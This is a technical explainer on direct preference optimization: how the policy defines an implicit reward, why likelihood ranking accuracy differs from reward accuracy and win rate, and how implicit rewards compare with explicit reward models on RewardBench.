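# Implicit reward models from direct preference optimization and how they generalize

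## How a language model trained on preferences defines a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and DPO adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first trained a separate reward model to score responses and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones.

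DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but the language model it trains defines an implicit reward. The implicit reward for a response is the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by a constant. The ratio is the probability that the trained model gives the response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. In the ideal case, the implicit reward ranks responses in the same way as a separately trained reward model. In practice the rankings differ, and researchers have since tried to find out by how much and why.

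Developers still use DPO. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their open reasoning models to imitate examples, then applied DPO, then reinforcement learning, and reported gains at each stage. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model of that name went through reinforcement learning, then DPO on a fixed dataset, then an online version of DPO.

### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

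A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in y. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (y⁺) and the other rejected (y⁻). Both responses typically come from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers.

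Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the better response, a difference of 2 means 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

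An explicit reward model is a language model with an added linear head, a layer that outputs one number in place of next-token probabilities. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimizing

L(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin. A pair with a margin of zero contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one with a margin of +1 contributes 0.31. A pair with a margin of −1, which the model ranks in the wrong order, contributes 1.31. Minimizing the loss finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

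### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the policy to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

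KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ over y of π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

One can estimate the divergence by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging each response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the policy often produces responses that are nearly impossible under the reference model.

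The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without it, a policy trained to maximize the score would drift to text where the score is unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, the rewards are 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and β is 0.1. A policy that matches the reference has an average reward of 0.04 and no penalty. A policy that always answers B has a reward of 0.2 but a penalty of 0.161, so its net value is 0.039, slightly worse than matching the reference. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65. Its average reward is 0.130 and its penalty is 0.047,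 for a net value of 0.082.

Searching for this optimum takes a lot of computation and memory for real language models. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to sample responses throughout training, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models that it must keep in memory at once. DPO needs two, the policy and the reference model.

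### The derivation of DPO

The saving is possible because the best policy has a formula. Fix a prompt. The policy has to maximize its own average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize, the average of

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, into the denominator, which becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This is almost a probability distribution: the reference model, with each response weighted up or down according to its reward. The weighted values just do not sum to one. Their sum is

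Z(x) = Σ over y of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, π_r. What is left to minimize is then KL( π ‖ π_r ) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_r. So the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

In the example with two responses, the weighted values are 0.8 for A and 0.2 · e² = 1.48 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives the 0.35 and 0.65 from before.

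Earlier work already contained this formula, and on its own it is hard to use, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of a hundred tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Instead of computing the policy from the reward, they took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

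The intractable sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses of a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference between their rewards. In the subtraction β log Z(x) cancels, and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ( β log [ π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] ).

Every term in it is now a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum and to fit it to the observed choices, just as one would fit a reward model. This gives the DPO loss:

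L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Set beside the loss of the explicit reward model, it is the same expression with a different reward in it, namely

r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so the implicit reward r̂ is zero for every response and each pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. Each update then raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ). The weight is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

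In principle, a reward of this special form can express as much as a free-standing one. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. This implicit reward lacks the term β log Z(x). In the two-response example, the true rewards were 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and the implicit rewards are −0.082 and 0.118. Both are lower by 0.082, so the gap between them is still 0.2. An implicit reward can therefore compare responses to one prompt, but its values for different prompts have no common zero. Explicit reward models have the same limitation when they learn from pairs alone.

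### One language model, two ways of reading off a score

The proof covers what the two kinds of reward can express, but not what they learn from a given dataset, which may depend on how the two models are built. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the models as nearly identical, since both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score.

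A language model has two parts. The backbone, usually a transformer network, turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a long vector of numbers h. An unembedding matrix, U, then converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores come the next-token probabilities. An explicit reward model discards U. It runs the prompt and the whole response through the backbone, takes the hidden representation at the end, and computes the inner product with a single learned vector u:

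r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩.

The implicit reward keeps U. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the implicit reward is a sum too:

r̂(x, y) = β · Σ over k of { log π(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) }.

An implicit reward model scores a response using the probability it assigns to each token, so the score depends directly on the exact wording at every position. In an explicit reward model, the wording affects the score only through the final representation.

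Scoring a response with the implicit reward requires running two language models, the policy and the reference model, while an explicit reward model needs only one pass. The implicit reward model can also write responses, which an explicit one cannot do once its unembedding matrix is removed. Because the reference model is frozen, the implicit reward of a response can rise only if the policy becomes more likely to write that response.

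### What the equivalence with reinforcement learning assumes

The derivation relates two ideal policies, the one that reinforcement learning would reach with the correct reward and the one that minimizes the DPO loss. They are the same under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook in the algebra.

The preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score. If raters on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

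The data must also be sufficient, and this is a heavier demand than it sounds. The algebra works with the true probability that a rater prefers one response to another, for all the responses that matter. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write out what perfect training on one pair would then produce. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

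π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = [ π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β).

If 73% of raters prefer one response to the other (α = 0.73), the optimal reward margin is 1.0. But Chen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority verdict. A single label amounts to α = 1, which makes the optimal margin infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss has no term for a response that appears in no pair, so that response's implicit reward is a side effect of training on others. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which the resulting policy favours responses from outside the training data.

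The closed-form optimum also assumes that the policy can give each response any probability, independently of the rest. But a neural network shares its weights among all responses, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others. Finally, training has to reach the optimum, but developers stop when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise, and Chen and colleagues found that this point is far from the theoretical optimum.

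Even if all of this held, the two procedures would train on different data. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses during training, including to prompts without preference data, and the reward model scores them. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and does not generate or score new responses.

### Reward accuracy, likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate

Researchers judge the outcome of preference training by three different measures, and confusion between them accounts for some apparent contradictions in the literature.

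Reward accuracy, for both explicit and implicit rewards, is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so an untrained implicit reward, which is zero everywhere, scores 50%.

Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It does not use a reference model. Chen and colleagues, who call it ranking accuracy, prefer it for practical purposes because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference.

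Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers the policy's own response to a prompt over a response from another source. It does not use the dataset's responses.

Reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy can differ even on a single pair. Suppose that β is 0.1, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues, and that the reference model strongly favours the response the rater rejected.

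| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −125 | −115 | −10 |
| Change through training | −5 | −15 | +10 |
| Implicit reward (change times 0.1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The reward margin is +1.0, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for likelihood ranking accuracy because the trained policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Before training, the factor was about 485 million. The reward margin is positive because it measures this improvement rather than the final likelihoods alone.

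The chosen response has also become about 150 times less probable. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Chen and colleagues cite several reports of both probabilities falling during training.

Chen and colleagues proved that a policy gives the chosen response the higher likelihood only when the pair's DPO loss has fallen to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability advantage for the rejected response. Here c is 20, so the loss, which began at 0.69 and is now 0.31, would have to reach 0.13. Even perfect training might not get it there. If 73% of raters prefer the chosen response, the policy in the table already has the optimal ratio for this pair, although it still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. The optimal policy would give the chosen response the higher likelihood only if more than 88% of raters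 preferred it. Likelihood ranking accuracy can therefore be low even when the implicit reward is good, so high reward accuracy does not show that the policy has become likely to write the better response.

Length also complicates the likelihood measure, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most one. Long responses therefore tend to have low probabilities whatever their quality, and chosen responses are usually longer. Suppose that the chosen response in the table has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100. The reference model then gives them average log-probabilities per token of −0.6 and −1.0, so the length-normalized likelihood ranks them correctly even before training. Chen and colleagues report both versions, but caution that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalized likelihood, which makes its practical meaning doubtful. Length affects the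 implicit reward less, because the additional tokens also lower the response's probability under the reference model.

Win rate can differ from both accuracies because it depends on the text the policy generates, not on the responses in the table. A log-probability of −115 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰, so the policy will never write either of those responses. A model could in principle classify the pairs in a dataset very well and still write badly.

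A win rate also depends on the judge. In the original DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best setting. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, the winner depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness, but 47% when asked only which summary covered the important points better.

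### Why the quality of the implicit reward matters

There are three reasons to study the implicit reward as well as what the trained model writes, even though DPO was meant to do without a reward model.

Developers use the implicit reward to label new data. In iterative DPO, the model writes several responses to each new prompt, a reward function ranks them, and the rankings supply pairs for another round of training. The implicit reward can rank the responses without extra training. But its mistakes become wrong labels in the next round, and it is more likely to make them on the new data than on the original pairs, because both the prompts and the model writing the responses have changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and explicit rewards partly because of this use.

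The implicit reward can also be used to score the steps of an unfinished response. This is useful in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a single score for a long solution does not show which step went wrong. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, adding up the terms for the tokens in one step gives a score for that step. An explicit reward model can do something similar by applying its linear head to the hidden representation at the end of each step. In both cases, experiments are needed to determine whether the step scores are meaningful.

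The third reason is that the implicit reward shows what preference training did to the policy. Rearranging its definition gives π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ). Of two responses to a prompt, training multiplied the probability of the one with the higher implicit reward by the larger factor. If the implicit reward ranks some class of responses wrongly, training has moved the policy in the wrong direction on that class. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of the implicit reward as evidence of how close the learned policy is to the optimal one.

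Rafailov and colleagues asked in their conclusion how a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward, and whether a DPO model could usefully label prompts for itself. Their only evidence on generalization came from one test, in which they applied models trained on Reddit posts to news articles. With GPT-4 as judge and each model always picking its most probable next token, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The result was encouraging for DPO as a way of training a policy, but the test scored text that the policies wrote themselves and did not measure how well the implicit reward ranks responses that someone else wrote.

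## DPO models ranking the pairs they were trained on

Chen and colleagues found that after DPO, policies usually don't give the chosen response the higher probability in most pairs, even among the pairs they were trained on. At least one later paper has described this result as a failure of the implicit reward, although Chen and colleagues measured likelihood.

### Likelihood ranking accuracy in public models

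Chen and colleagues tested how often open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, gave the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one, using samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. The models with preference training mostly ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On the validation split of AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with human judgements of two responses to each, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly by length-normalized likelihood and 42% by raw likelihood, the probability of the whole response.

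Two of the DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, also have pre-DPO versions, so comparing the two versions of each shows what the training changed. HH-RLHF, in the table, is a dataset of conversations with an assistant in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies.

| Model | HH-RLHF test, normalized | HH-RLHF test, raw | AlpacaFarm, normalized | AlpacaFarm, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | 49.5% | 46.2% | 54.5% | 41.5% |
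| Zephyr after DPO | 50.9% | 46.5% | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 51.8% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 51.4% | 46.1% | 53.4% | 42.1% |

No figure changes by more than 1.4 points, and some decrease. For comparison, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points.

On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt, a model has to put all four in the right order. The models score between 1% and 4%, while a random order would be right 4% of the time. On the Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise dataset, most models reach more than 90% by length-normalized likelihood. Llama 2 7B reaches 93.6% there with no preference training at all, so the pairs must be easy.

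### How high the accuracy could be

Since even perfect training can leave some rejected responses with the higher likelihood, Chen and colleagues calculated an idealized ranking accuracy to find out how much of the shortfall this explains. They started from their formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's likelihood ratio by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. With c again standing for the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when

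log [ α/(1 − α) ] > βc,

and the idealized accuracy is the share of pairs that meet this condition. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that both methods can end with a policy that favours the rejected response.

The calculation requires votes from several raters on each pair, and AlpacaFarm publishes votes from four. Where the vote was unanimous, Chen and colleagues gave the losing side a share of 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. They did not know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median of the five results.

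| Model | Normalized, measured | Normalized, ideal | Raw, measured | Raw, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gap between measured and ideal accuracy ranges from 19 points (Gemma, normalized) to 59 points (Llama 2, raw). The last two models were trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and their results are no better.

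The exact size of the gaps is doubtful, though. A larger β always lowers the ideal accuracy, so Zephyr's lowest raw ideal, 90%, must belong to β = 10. At that value, even a unanimous vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by only about 2. Zephyr's starting model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so reaching 90% would require nearly half of all pairs to have two responses whose likelihoods are within a factor of 2 of each other. The likelihoods of whole responses are rarely that close. The length-normalized ideals look more plausible, but they come from putting per-token averages into a formula derived for whole responses.

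A large gap probably remains at the values of β that developers use. With β = 0.1, a three-to-one vote shifts the log-ratio by 11 and a unanimous vote shifts it by 69. With β = 0.01, the shifts are ten times as large. These shifts should be enough to reverse most of the reference model's errors, but the trained models reversed hardly any.

### Following training pairs through DPO

Many developers don't document their training data, so the public models may not have been trained on the pairs in these tests. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own models on HH-RLHF. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using three random seeds for each. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model and, for the two smaller ones, also β. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs and Llama 2 for one.

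They then tracked 1,000 of the training pairs, sorting them at each step into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. The loss fell and the reward margin grew throughout, except among pairs that the reference model ranked correctly and the policy did not. The policy rarely changed the order of a pair. In the Pythia run that they describe most closely, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point, when a developer would normally stop training. For most runs of the two smaller models, the lowest point came at the end of the first pass through the data. Accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the validation loss had long been rising and the model was overfitting.

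So DPO mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. The supervised fine-tuning before it had not corrected the misordered pairs. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses alone, ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They consider this unsurprising because this training contains no information about which response is worse.

### The loss at which a pair changes order

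A short piece of algebra explains how the loss can fall so far while the order stays the same. Write m for the policy's own log-ratio in favour of the chosen response:

m = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x).

The reward margin is β(m + c), so the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(β(m + c)). The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is zero or more. Since the loss falls as m rises, this gives the threshold stated in the first section: the order is right exactly when the loss is no higher than

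−log σ(βc).

If the reference model already has the right order, c is negative and this threshold is above 0.69, the loss at the start of training. The policy keeps the right order as long as the loss stays below the threshold. If the reference model has the wrong order, c is positive and the threshold drops quickly as c grows. The table shows this for β = 0.1.

| c | Loss at which the order changes | Weight of the pair's update at that point | Majority needed for the ideal policy to change the order |
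|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

The example pair from the first section has c = 20, and training reduced its loss only to 0.31. The pair influences training less as its loss falls. The weight of its update was 0.5 at the start, is 0.27 now, and would be 0.12 when the order of the two responses changed.

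Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this effect premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model's log-ratio is −3 and the policy's is −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, but the weight has already dropped to 0.12.

Whether that is premature depends on what the training is for. Even the ideal policy changes the order only if the majority for the chosen response is larger than the figure in the last column of the table. The weight is a problem only when nearly everyone agrees with the label and the update is too weak to reflect that agreement.

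One pair that Chen and colleagues list as hard to learn comes from the end of a conversation about VPN services, where the user says he will check a review site. The chosen reply gives more than a hundred words of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected reply is 457.6. Even with β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, the loss would have to drop to about 0.01 for the model to rank the chosen reply higher, but it averaged 3.05 over three seeds.

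Chen and colleagues suggest stronger reference models as a remedy, along with versions of DPO that use fresh responses from the model being trained. A stronger reference model may not help much by itself. Yuan and colleagues tested one already trained with SimPO, a method that trains on likelihoods without a reference model, and it still gave the rejected response the higher likelihood in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Some of these errors may be due to differences in length, however, because SimPO normalizes for length while their count compared the total likelihoods of whole responses.

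### What the result implies for the implicit reward

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly once the loss on that pair drops below 0.69, even if the model is still far from giving the preferred response the higher likelihood. The implicit reward could therefore rank nearly all of the pairs correctly even though the public models' likelihoods rank only 40% to 55% of them correctly. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, after DPO, the implicit reward and the likelihood rank the two responses the same way only about half the time.

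Chen and colleagues draw the distinction, but it is easy to miss. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits them with showing that DPO often fails to correct rankings that the implicit reward model got wrong before training. But before training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so there are no rankings to correct.

The result also doesn't show that the implicit reward ranks well. The average loss of 3.05 on the VPN pair means that the reward margin was negative in at least one of the three runs, so the implicit reward was wrong there too. The same is true of two other hard pairs, with average losses of 2.2 and 0.95. These are extreme cases, and we would need a separate measurement to know how often the implicit reward is right on unseen pairs.

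Although users read text sampled from the policy, Chen and colleagues study likelihoods because researchers designed many preference training methods with ranking by likelihood in mind. They explicitly recommend ranking accuracy only as a way to study what the training does, not as a measure of a model's quality.

Length is a good reason for that caution. A raw accuracy below 50% is worse than chance, which is odd if the measure is about quality. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments ranked by votes, every model has a raw accuracy between 23% and 25%. GPT-2, at 23.9%, is level with the 7-billion-parameter models. One would expect such uniform results if likelihood is mostly higher for the shorter response and voters mostly favour the longer one. Normalizing for length raises the scores to between 40% and 46%, so length accounts for much of the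 deficit. It doesn't account for everything, since the normalized scores on HH-RLHF are still close to 50%.

Chen and colleagues also warn that poor ranking accuracy could cause harmful feedback loops when language models judge their own or other models' responses. This would follow if the judge compared raw likelihoods. A model that labels data with its implicit reward doesn't compare raw likelihoods, and a model that gives its verdict in words uses neither measure.

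### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B to test whether a policy that ranks more pairs correctly also writes better, which matters if users only see what the policy writes. At several points during DPO, they had the policy answer 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. This wasn't ordinary overfitting, since the loss on test pairs was still going down.

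A second experiment varied the reference model's influence by multiplying c in the loss by a factor γ, which makes the loss on a pair −log σ(β(m + γc)). Nine models were trained, each with a different γ between 0 and 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. With γ = 0 the reference model drops out, and a misranked pair keeps more than half of its maximum weight until the policy ranks it correctly. For γ of 1.25 and above, where the reference model has more influence than in DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Much as in the first experiment, the two measures rose together across the nine models while they stayed near the reference model, but farther away the win rate declined as ranking accuracy increased.

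Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mainly in pretraining. Their experiments used a single training dataset and can't establish the cause.

Later work with newer models again found low ranking accuracy, but also found a way to raise it without lowering win rate. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with DPO, and it ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly by raw likelihood. Their modified version, HyPO, sets c to zero only for pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly. HyPO raised accuracy to 60.4% and increased the win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for response length, from 24.3% to 28.8%. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the chosen response helped less, giving an accuracy of 56.3% and a win rate of 26.1%.

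HyPO gives the pair in the worked example a weight of 0.73, while DPO gives it 0.27. The larger weight is useful if the label is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the mistake when the label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly. The same change to the loss improved both ranking and win rate, so the results don't prove that better ranking caused the higher win rate.

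Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that correcting more ranking errors does not necessarily make a model write better. Their method, FocalPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by a power of the probability that the implicit reward gives to the label, which reduces the influence of misranked pairs (those with negative reward margins). The length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 20.6% to 22.5% with Mistral 7B. When they instead put more weight on misranked pairs, the model did worse than with DPO.

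HyPO and FocalPO change the treatment of different pairs, though their effects seem opposed. The pair in the worked example has a positive reward margin, so FocalPO leaves its weight almost unchanged, at 0.26. FocalPO mainly affects pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly, many of which may have doubtful labels.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can also diverge for a theoretical reason. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions that a measure of a language model's output must meet to reflect preference data and nothing else. (Zhang also co-wrote the ranking study.) First, when the model always gives one response and its competitor always gives another, the measure must rise with the share of raters who prefer the model's response. Second, when the responses vary, the measure must weight each comparison by how often it would occur. They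 prove that only win rate and its variants that first apply an increasing function to the preference probabilities satisfy both conditions.

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because it counts responses that the model would almost never write. An update can improve the order of two responses in the dataset while shifting probability to bad responses outside it. The DPO loss then falls and ranking accuracy may rise, but the win rate drops. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this explains the divergence in the Pythia experiments, and they advise developers to choose training checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. When they used reinforcement learning to optimize win rate directly, the results fell well short of the win rates that theory predicted, apparently because the optimization is difficult.

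They apply the same objection to reward accuracy, and it also holds there when reward accuracy is used to measure how well a model writes. But a developer who uses the implicit reward to label new data needs it to rank existing responses, some of which the policy would rarely write. For that purpose, the win rate is of little use, and the relevant measure is reward accuracy on the responses being labeled.

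## How accurately implicit and explicit rewards rank unseen responses

DPO models rank responses poorly by likelihood, but that doesn't determine how well their implicit rewards rank them. Researchers have measured the accuracy of implicit rewards in two ways. Some compare public DPO models with public explicit reward models on the same benchmark. Others train both kinds of reward from the same language model and preference pairs, then test them on unseen pairs.

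### DPO models on RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, a set of test pairs for reward models, and ran more than 80 models on it. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model scores the better response higher, so guessing yields 50%. The benchmark has four main sections. Chat contains pairs with a clear difference in quality, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and polished responses that miss what the user asked. Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals to harmful answers without also preferring needless refusals. Reasoning pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth section, Prior Sets, takes pairs from four older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others towards the overall score.

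For a DPO model, Lambert and colleagues compared the implicit rewards of the two responses. They didn't need to know β because it multiplies both rewards equally. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Reward | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
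| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | implicit | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | implicit | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | implicit | 71.8 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |

The seven open models with the highest overall scores are all classifiers, a group that consists mostly of explicit reward models. StableLM, the best DPO model, ranks eighth, but much of its deficit comes from the older datasets. It would average 81.0 on the four main sections alone, ahead of RM-Mistral-7B at 79.8.

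On Prior Sets, the DPO models score close to chance while the leading explicit models score between 71% and 75%, partly because some explicit models had trained on the training splits of these datasets. But Lambert and colleagues point out that the Starling models also did well without that training. They conclude that DPO models fail to generalize to these test sets, but add that nobody yet understands the datasets' limitations.

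Some DPO models did unusually well on Chat Hard. One part of it pairs a correct response with a response to a similar but different prompt. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of those pairs correctly and SOLAR 10.7B Instruct 80.6%, compared with 67.9% for ArmoRM, the overall leader, and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B.

### Scoring without the reference model

Running two language models to score one response is inconvenient, and developers don't always say which reference model they used. Lambert and colleagues therefore also scored 14 DPO models by the policy's likelihood alone. Every model's accuracy fell, by 4.5 to 18.0 points and 11.6 on average, to between 59% and 67%. Zephyr-7B-beta, one of the models with near-chance likelihood rankings in the study by Chen and colleagues, fell from 75.4% to 64.5%.

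The losses were largest in Safety (10 to 49 points) and Chat Hard (10 to 31 points). In Reasoning, however, 11 of the 14 models improved at least slightly. Many of the code pairs there differ in only one or two tokens, so the two responses have almost the same length and style. A language model trained on the programming language will probably assign the faulty version a lower probability, even without preference training.

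When Lambert and colleagues replaced the reference model with a similar one that had a different base, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, which was worse than using no reference model. This is a practical weakness of implicit rewards, since an explicit reward model doesn't need a reference model.

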